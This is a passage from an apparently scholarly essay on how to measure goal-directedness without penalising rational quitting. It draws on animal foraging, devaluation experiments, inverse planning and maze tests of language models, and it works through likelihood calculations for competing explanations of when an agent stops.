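Whether the measure penalises rational quitting depends on how the researcher describes the goal. Suppose a mouse can fetch the cheese or stay where it is. The cheese is nearby half the time and far away the other half, and the mouse always fetches it when it is near and never when it is far. If the hypothesised goal is just to get cheese, distance shouldn't matter, so the best prediction is that the mouse fetches the cheese half the time wherever it is. That is no better than random choice, so the mouse scores 0, the lowest possible score. If the hypothesised goal is to get cheese without walking too far, the prediction is perfect and the mouse gets the highest possible score, 0.69.

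MacDermott and colleagues can also search a class of possible goals for the one that best predicts the agent's behaviour, but the search will show that the agent is trying to limit its walking only if the researcher has included distance among the variables. They warn that the score can be misleadingly low if nobody measured what the agent was pursuing, and that a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't necessarily mean the agent lacks one.

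The researchers tested the measure on simple agents in a grid of 40 squares, not on language models. As expected, agents scored lower when more of their moves were random. Agents that moved optimally also scored lower when the researchers enlarged the target area, because a larger target is easier to reach by accident.

### Goals out of reach

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that these measures have problems when an agent can't affect whether it reaches its goal. They imagine the mouse in a grid with no cheese. Every route is equally good, so a mouse searching desperately can't be distinguished from one wandering about. They also replace the mouse with a stone, which can't move regardless of what it wants, and the cheese with a black hole, which the mouse will fall into whichever way it goes.

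MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that an agent's score is always zero for a goal it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get for wanting cheese in a grid that has none, so it doesn't show that the mouse lacks that goal. They are right, and their point matters for any test that uses impossible tasks. A mouse that searches for an hour and one that sits down at once both score zero, so an experimenter has to put cheese in the grid to learn which one wants it.

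Rajcic and Søgaard accept that Everitt and colleagues' approach could in theory handle these cases, because it compares an agent with the best it could do given its abilities. For the stone, though, the best possible return equals the random return, so the formula divides zero by zero and gives no score. A missing score is less misleading than a zero, which someone could mistake for evidence of indifference.

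They also raise the familiar problem of how specifically to describe a goal, since a mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece or just something to eat. Behavior is even harder to interpret when other agents are present. A mouse that walks away from the cheese while a rival is watching may have a poor sense of smell or may be bluffing.

Some researchers conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, because any score describes how well a researcher's model fits a system, not a property of the system alone. They don't reject such measures as practical tools, but want researchers to be open about their assumptions. A mouse that fetches only nearby cheese supports their view, since its score depends entirely on the researcher's hypothesis about its goal and costs. But a researcher who states a goal and its costs beforehand can still test whether they predict behaviour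 better than a rival hypothesis.

### A maze with a useless key

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on mazes drawn as grids of text characters. The model could see the whole maze, chose one step at a time, and was told to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The grids were 7 to 15 squares across and ranged from completely open to dense mazes. In the smallest grids, 97% of the model's steps were the best available, compared with 79% in the largest. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just following a habit such as heading right.

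The researchers limited each run in these mazes to 1.5 times the number of steps in the shortest path, to filter out runs in which the model was stuck going back and forth. If the shortest path takes 20 steps, the limit is 30, which leaves room for five steps in the wrong direction, since each takes another to undo. If the shortest path takes four steps, there is room for only one. The model had no option to stop, so failed runs ended because it ran out of steps, not because it gave up.

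In another experiment, the model had to pick up a key to open a door that blocked its way, and it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still reached the goal in almost 99% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them. Of the steps that weren't the best available, 75% were towards the key. In a third kind of maze, two equally short paths led to the goal and one passed over a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal 71% of the time, compared with 76% in the same maze without a key, though the researchers don't report whether this difference was statistically significant.

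Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress, as in many games. The prompt may have contributed, since it explained how keys work and stressed that the model must pick one up before it can open a door. Either way, the detours show that persistence can serve something other than the stated goal. An observer who measured effort by counting steps would conclude that the model tried harder on the runs in which it collected a useless key.

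### Looking inside the model

A wrong turn can come from a mistaken belief about the maze, just as a bird can leave a branch with plenty of food because it thinks the branch is empty. To look for such beliefs, Arghal and colleagues trained small neural networks, called probes, to reconstruct the maze from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity. The best probes identified about 70% to 76% of squares correctly. They usually placed the model and the goal close to their true positions, but reconstructed the walls less precisely.

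The researchers then checked the model's mistakes against these reconstructed maps. On average, 58% of the steps that were wrong in the real maze would have been right on the map. They conclude that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is a promising way to separate the two, but they don't report how often a random wrong step would also have been right on the map. In the largest grids, 61% of the steps that were wrong on the map were right in the real maze, so the probe seems to have missed some of the model's information about the maze.

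A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. To test this, the researchers replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a similar maze in which the model or the goal had moved. Replacing it in one layer never changed the model's next step in 456 attempts, but replacing it in every layer at once always did. The information that guides the model's choice therefore seems to be spread across layers, and the experiment doesn't show that the model acts on the particular map the probes recovered.

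Rajcic and Søgaard are more sceptical of looking for goals inside a model, because different systems can pursue the same goal in different ways, and part of a goal may lie outside the system, as when a mouse finds cheese by looking for something yellow. They trained up to 1,000 simple classifiers, each on one of two tasks, then tried to tell from the weights which task each had learned, and did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against probes like those of Arghal and colleagues, which examined a language model's activity while it worked rather than the weights of very simple networks.

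Arghal and colleagues avoided mazes with hidden squares because the models did badly on them. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a more capable model, retraced its path for no reason and headed for dead ends it had already seen. Its written reasoning was mostly about the next step and rarely about where it had been. It would have scored well on a count of steps taken, but a forager that doesn't keep track of which patches it has emptied can't decide well when to leave one.

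## How to test for a goal without penalising rational quitting

Existing measures of goal-directedness in language models can give a low score to an agent that stopped for a good reason. In a fairer test, the researcher first predicts when an agent with the goal would stop, then compares that prediction with when the tested agent stops. Stopping too late and stopping too early both count as errors.

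### Before the test begins

The researcher should first write down the goal and at least one rival explanation. For a bird feeding in a wood, the goal might be to collect as much food as possible over a long day, and the rival might be that the bird leaves every tree after the same number of minutes, regardless of conditions. Without a rival, she can report only that the goal predicted the departures fairly well, when a fixed habit might have predicted them better.

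She then fixes how long each flight takes, how much energy the bird uses to feed and fly, and how much food the other trees hold. The bird also has to be able to count on finding those trees. *Efficient planning and implementation of optimal foraging strategies under energetic constraints* points out that the marginal value theorem assumes a forager will reliably find another patch after it leaves. A bird that doubts it will find one should stay longer, and a researcher who can see the next tree would wrongly call this over-staying.

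She also has to establish what the bird can do and what it knows. She can test separately whether it can find the food and notice that the food is running out, much as Everitt and colleagues tested language models on subtasks. She can also give it time to learn the distances between trees. If the bird has only ever met trees five minutes apart, its first departure in a sparser wood reflects what it expected and is little evidence of what it wants. She needs to know the bird's abilities and knowledge before she can calculate when a bird with this goal should leave.

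### A worked example

In the wood from the earlier calculations, the marginal value theorem gives a best stay of 8.6 minutes when flights take 5 minutes and 15.1 minutes when they take 20. The researcher watches a bird make one visit at each distance, and it leaves after 8 minutes at the shorter distance and 14 at the longer. She knows from other visits that a bird's departure times are normally distributed around the time it aims for, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes.

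The rival explanation is a single fixed time. The one that fits these two departures best is 11 minutes, halfway between them. With normal errors, the likelihood of the departures under either explanation is proportional to

e^(−S/2σ²)

where S is the sum of the squared errors and σ is the standard deviation. The goal model is wrong by 0.6 and 1.1 minutes, so S is 1.57. The fixed time is wrong by 3 minutes twice, so S is 18. The ratio of the two likelihoods is

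e^((18 − 1.57)/8) ≈ 7.8

The bird's departures therefore favour the goal model by about 8 to 1. This ratio understates the evidence for the goal model, because the researcher picked the fixed time of 11 minutes after seeing the data but calculated the goal model's predictions beforehand. If she had initially treated every fixed time from 0 to 30 minutes as equally likely, the odds would be about 66 to 1.

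Now compare this bird with a creature of habit that always stays 15 minutes.

| | Stay with 5-minute flights | Stay with 20-minute flights | Average stay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal model | 8.6 | 15.1 | 11.9 |
| Bird | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| Creature of habit | 15 | 15 | 15 |

A raw persistence score, such as the average stay, would rank the creature of habit above the bird. But when flights are short, the creature of habit gets about 8% less food per minute than it could, while the bird gets about 0.1% less. By the same likelihood calculation, the departures of the creature of habit are about 170 times as probable under a fixed time as under the goal model.

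A test that penalised only early departures would have the same flaw as the persistence score. The bird would be penalised at both distances and the creature hardly at all, although the creature leaves 0.1 minutes early after long flights and 6.4 minutes late after short ones. Testing only with long flights would be just as misleading, because the creature's 15-minute stay is nearly optimal after those.

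Two departures are still weak evidence. If the bird made a second visit at each distance and left at the same times, the odds would rise to about 60 to 1. But if its departures typically scattered by 6 minutes instead of 2, the original pair would favour the goal model by only about 1.3 to 1. The researcher therefore needs enough repeated visits to estimate the scatter.

### Changing the conditions

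The goal model did well in this example because it predicted a change. Varying the conditions also has some theoretical support. MacDermott and colleagues describe an earlier definition by Kenton and colleagues, in which an agent is a system that adapts when the mechanism of its environment changes.

A researcher can vary more than travel time. The table shows what a bird that maximizes its food should do in the wood with 5-minute flights, where it normally stays 8.6 minutes.

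| Change | Predicted stay on an ordinary tree, unless stated (minutes) |
| --- | --- |
| Flights take 20 minutes | 15.1 |
| Half the other trees hold twice as much food | 4.1 |
| Each minute on a tree costs 2 units more than a minute of flying | 6.9 |
| The food on one rare tree is worth twice as much | 15.5 on that tree |
| All food is worth twice as much | 8.6 |

The last prediction is a weak test by itself, because a bird with no interest in food would also stay for the same length of time. It becomes useful alongside the previous prediction, because a bird seeking food should change how long it stays when one tree improves, but not when every tree improves in the same way.

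A researcher should also pick conditions in which the rival explanations give different predictions. Suppose long flights tire the bird, and it rests on each tree for six minutes plus 0.4 minutes for every minute it has just flown. This rule gives 8 and 14 minutes, exactly matching the original departures. For a 60-minute flight it gives 30 minutes, while the marginal value theorem gives 22.2. If the scatter is still 2 minutes, a single departure at 22 minutes would favour the goal model by nearly 3,000 to 1.

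Webb, Steffan and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison with eight mice in *Foraging animals use dynamic Bayesian updating to model meta-uncertainty in environment representations*. The mice ran between spouts at the two ends of a track 1 or 4 metres long, and sugar water arrived more and more slowly during each visit. The mice stayed longer at a spout when the track was longer and when the supply declined more gradually, as the theorem predicts.

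Yet the theorem predicted the length of individual visits no better than a rule that each mouse always stays for its own average time. The typical error was 4.90 seconds for the theorem and 4.88 for the fixed stay. Webb and colleagues then replaced the true rates of decline and travel times with the beliefs about them that best explained the stays, and the error fell to 4.10 seconds. The mice behaved as if they thought the sugar water ran out more slowly than it did.

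This is a good reason to find out what an agent believes before judging when it leaves. But Webb and colleagues inferred the mice's beliefs from the same stays they were trying to explain, and let those beliefs differ between environments, which made the model very flexible. A stricter test would estimate a mouse's beliefs from some tracks and use them to predict its stays on others. The mice also made shorter visits as a session went on, perhaps because they were tired or full, so a researcher who changes conditions within a session should vary the order of the conditions.

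### What the agent does next

A researcher can learn more from a departure by watching what the animal does next. A bird that left a branch because the food was running out should look for food somewhere else, whereas a bird that was sheltering there from the rain has no particular reason to.

An observer can test whether a bird is looking for food or shelter by offering it two trees at the same distance, one with caterpillars and one without, and making sure it knows which is which. Suppose a hungry bird would choose the tree with caterpillars 90% of the time and a sheltering bird would choose it 50% of the time. If the bird chooses the tree with caterpillars after each of five departures, the odds are about 19 to 1 that it was hungry, assuming the two were equally likely at the start. A hungry bird may still go to the other tree if a hawk is sitting near the food, so the risk at each tree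 has to be equal too.

Returning to an abandoned task is also evidence of a goal, as Mayer and Freund's experiment on competing goals suggested. The researcher can refill the first tree, let the bird see that she has refilled it, and see whether it comes back. She should also visit the tree on other days without refilling it, in case the bird is responding to her. Similarly, if a language model stopped because a program's tests contradicted its specification, the researcher can correct the tests and offer the task again.

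Failure to return is weaker evidence, because the agent may have found something better. The climber who turned back in a storm may not try again on the next clear day if she has since booked a trip to a higher mountain.

### Making the outcome worthless

In outcome devaluation, a test used by psychologists who study learning, stopping counts as evidence of a goal. An animal learns to work for a reward, the experimenter makes the reward unattractive, and the animal then gets a chance to work for it again. An animal that was working for the reward should work less, while one acting from habit should carry on.

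*Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) describes experiments in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. Away from the lever, some of the rats received the food paired with an injection that made them ill. Those rats later pressed less. Scoring purposefulness by persistence would have ranked them below rats that kept pressing for food they no longer wanted.

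Experimenters usually withhold the reward during the final test because, as *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* explains, delivering it would allow new learning. A rat that pressed the lever, got a sickening pellet and then stopped might have learned only then that pressing has bad results. If it presses less without receiving any pellets, it must be combining what it already knew about the lever with what it has since learned about the food.

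An animal might also press less because it is full or unwell. To rule this out, *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* compared two flavours of liquid food. Before each test, mice spent 45 minutes drinking either the flavour they had pressed the lever for or a different one. They drank similar amounts of both, but mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had worked for.

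The method can give the wrong result if the reward keeps its value. In some experiments, people learned to press keys for two snacks, then ate one of the snacks until they were supposed to be sick of it. Many went on pressing for that snack, and the researchers concluded that these participants were acting from habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suggest that many still wanted it. They knew they could save the food for later, and some may have pressed out of boredom.

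Vázquez-Millán and colleagues ran a version with money, in which one of the two outcomes came to mean a loss. They analysed data from 107 students, who had trained for either one day or three. Most now responded as people pursuing a goal would, and the amount of training made no difference. The devaluation tended to have worked less well for those who seemed habitual, and the researchers found the same pattern in an unplanned reanalysis of data from two of the earlier experiments.

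A drop in the average rating of a snack doesn't show that every participant stopped wanting it. In any test that changes what an outcome is worth, the experimenter has to check that each individual values the outcome differently afterwards.

### Working backwards from choices to goals

Devaluation shows whether an outcome matters to an agent. Researchers use inverse planning to estimate what the agent wants and how much. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* describes the two parts of the method. A forward model simulates what an approximately rational agent would do, given certain beliefs, preferences and costs. The researcher then uses Bayes' theorem to infer which beliefs, preferences and costs most likely produced the behaviour she observed.

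Suppose keen climbers turn back 90% of the time in a storm and 5% of the time in clear weather, while lukewarm climbers turn back 95% and 60% of the time. If a climber turns back in clear weather, the odds that she is lukewarm rise by a factor of 12. If she turns back in a storm, they rise by a factor of only about 1.06, because nearly everyone turns back in a storm. An observer who ignored the weather would treat both retreats as equally strong evidence that she is lukewarm.

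People seem to make such inferences early in life. In the *Dangerous Ground* experiments, one-year-olds watched agents cross drops of different heights and used the danger an agent accepted to judge how much it valued what was on the other side.

The likelihood comparison in the worked example is a small case of inverse planning, with one goal and one habit. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, developed a more general version. They calculate how well a system's behaviour fits a set of possible goals and how well it fits a set of "devices", which are rules that map what the system senses directly to what it does. If both kinds of explanation start out equally likely, the probability that the system is an agent is

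(likelihood under goals) / (likelihood under goals + likelihood under devices)

With odds of 7.8 to 1, this gives about 89% for the bird. Orseau and colleagues tried the method on an object moving around a grid with four coloured balloons as possible goals. In their model, an object that gives up on one balloon and heads for another can still count as an agent, as long as it doesn't switch often.

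### The hidden-cost objection

All of this depends on knowing the agent's constraints. *Goal-Directed Planning and Goal Understanding by Extended Active Inference* reports a proposal by the psychologist Gergely Csibra and his colleagues that an observer explains an action by relating it to a goal and to the constraints on what the agent can do. Anyone who knows two of these three can infer the third. But if an observer knows only the action, many combinations of goal and constraints could explain it, so a defender can make any departure from the goal look rational by supposing a constraint that nobody noticed.

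Suppose a bird leaves each tree after 3 minutes when flights between trees take 5 minutes. This is far too soon for a bird that only wants food, but it would be exactly right if each minute on a tree were 6.7 units worse for the bird than a minute of flying, perhaps because the perches hurt its feet. Someone could explain any other early departure by choosing a different number, and late ones by saying that the bird dreads flying.

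Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent as a reward function, which specifies what it wants, combined with a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. So even an observer who knew what the bird would do in every situation couldn't deduce what it wants without assuming something about how it plans.

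An obvious reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help, because several absurd explanations are about as simple as a sensible one, or simpler:

- The bird wants nothing, and its planner produces the same behaviour whatever it wants.
- The bird is perfectly rational, and what it wants at each moment is to do exactly what it does.
- The bird wants to avoid food, and plans so badly that it does everything a food-lover would do.

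The last of these comes from reversing both the reward and the planner in a sensible explanation, which adds almost nothing to its complexity. Trying more environments won't rule it out, because the two reversals cancel in every environment. Observing the bird in enough environments would remove most of the ambiguity if the observer could assume that it plans perfectly, but real agents make mistakes of unknown kinds.

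Better data can't refute this theorem, but a researcher faces an easier problem than the one it describes. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows everything the bird will do, so there is nothing left to predict. The researcher has seen only a few departures and has to predict the next ones, and a hidden drawback that explains the first departure may predict the others badly.

The bird that leaves after 3 minutes might dislike the perches, think it can average 7.4 units a minute elsewhere, in either wood, when the true figure is lower, or be acting out of habit. Flights take 5 minutes in the last two columns.

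| Explanation | 5-minute flights | 20-minute flights | All food worth ten times as much | One rare tree with twice as much food |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dislikes the perches | 3.0 | 3.7 | 8.0 | 9.9 |
| Overrates other trees | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 9.9 |
| Leaves by habit | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

All three fit the original departure. If food becomes ten times as valuable, only the bird that dislikes the perches should stay much longer, provided that its discomfort doesn't grow with the value of food. If it still leaves after 3 minutes, someone could defend the discomfort explanation by saying that the discomfort also increased tenfold. That would be a new assumption, made after the prediction failed, and it would need its own evidence.

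The researcher can also measure the perch's discomfort separately in terms of food, as Brown did for danger by using leftover seed. She could offer the bird the same food on one of these perches and on a soft one that is no more uncomfortable than flying. If the bird is finding 6.7 units a minute more when it quits the first perch than when it quits the soft one, its departures from the trees make sense. If the difference is only 0.5 units a minute, the discomfort would shorten its best stay from 8.6 minutes to about 8.1, and something else must explain why it leaves after 3 minutes.

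This measurement assumes that the bird is roughly rational when it chooses between perches and that the perches bother it equally in both places. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and say that people must share some of them, because we often agree about what others want. The researcher can state her assumptions in advance and check whether they keep giving good predictions, but she can't derive them from the bird's behaviour alone. That behaviour can't refute the theory that the bird hates food and is hopeless at avoiding it, though this theory makes no predictions beyond those she already has.

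### When to call the result undetermined

The researcher should decide beforehand how strong the evidence must be. If she requires odds of 20 to 1 in either direction, the worked example's odds of 8 to 1 are inconclusive and she needs more visits. MacDermott and colleagues prefer a continuous measure of goal-directedness to a yes-or-no notion of agency, and she can follow them by reporting the odds alongside the verdict.

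More visits won't help if the explanations make the same predictions in every condition the researcher can create. If a wood contains only caterpillars, she can't tell whether a bird wants caterpillars specifically or will eat any insect. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system doesn't remove this problem. In the bird's case, she could conclude that it wants food and leave the question about caterpillars open until she has offered it some beetles.

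The result is also undetermined if the tester couldn't establish what the agent was able to do, what it knew or what it saved by stopping, or if nothing the agent did could affect the outcome. In all these cases, an agent that has the goal might still score low.

To conclude that an agent lacks a goal, and not just that the test failed to find one, a researcher needs conditions in which an agent that had the goal, and was able and informed enough to pursue it, would have acted differently. Even with odds of 170 to 1 in favour of a fixed time, the creature of habit might want food and not have noticed that the flights had changed. The researcher would have to show that it could tell long flights from short ones, and that it didn't go to food when it left.

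### Passing the test with a built-in rule

An organism can also pass much of this test without knowing what it is seeking. In *Slime moulds use heuristics based on within-patch experience*, Latty and Beekman studied patch leaving in two species of slime mould, giant single-celled organisms with no brain. Each piece of rich food that *Physarum polycephalum* engulfed cut its chance of leaving at any given moment by 59%. It was also about 3.3 times as likely to leave a patch in the light, which harms it, as one in the dark. It therefore responded to both the quality of the patch and the harm of staying.

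Latty and Beekman suggest that contact with food makes the slime mould move more slowly and search more closely, which keeps it in the patch without memory or learning. Searching elsewhere can have an equally simple basis. Reid, Beekman and colleagues found in *Amoeboid organism uses extracellular secretions to make smart foraging decisions* that the same species uses its own secretions to avoid places it has already exploited. McNickle and Cahill (2009) report in *Plant root growth and the marginal value theorem* that plants also invest more time and effort in richer patches of soil. They take this as support for the theorem, though a richer patch should lengthen the stay only for some gain functions.

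Passing the test therefore shows only that a system is goal-directed in the behavioural sense, meaning that a goal predicts what it does better than the rival explanations do. Orseau and colleagues give the example of a neural network from AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. The network can play at a high level without searching ahead, by reacting to the position on the board. A full description of its rule would be a long list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts its moves well.

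To test whether an agent represents the outcome it is working for, a researcher needs a change that no built-in rule could have prepared it for. Natural selection can give a slime mould a rule for leaving bright places, because its ancestors met them, but it couldn't have given Adams and Dickinson's rats a rule about levers. The rats learned about the lever in one setting and about the bad food in another, and had to combine the two before they had any reason to stop pressing.
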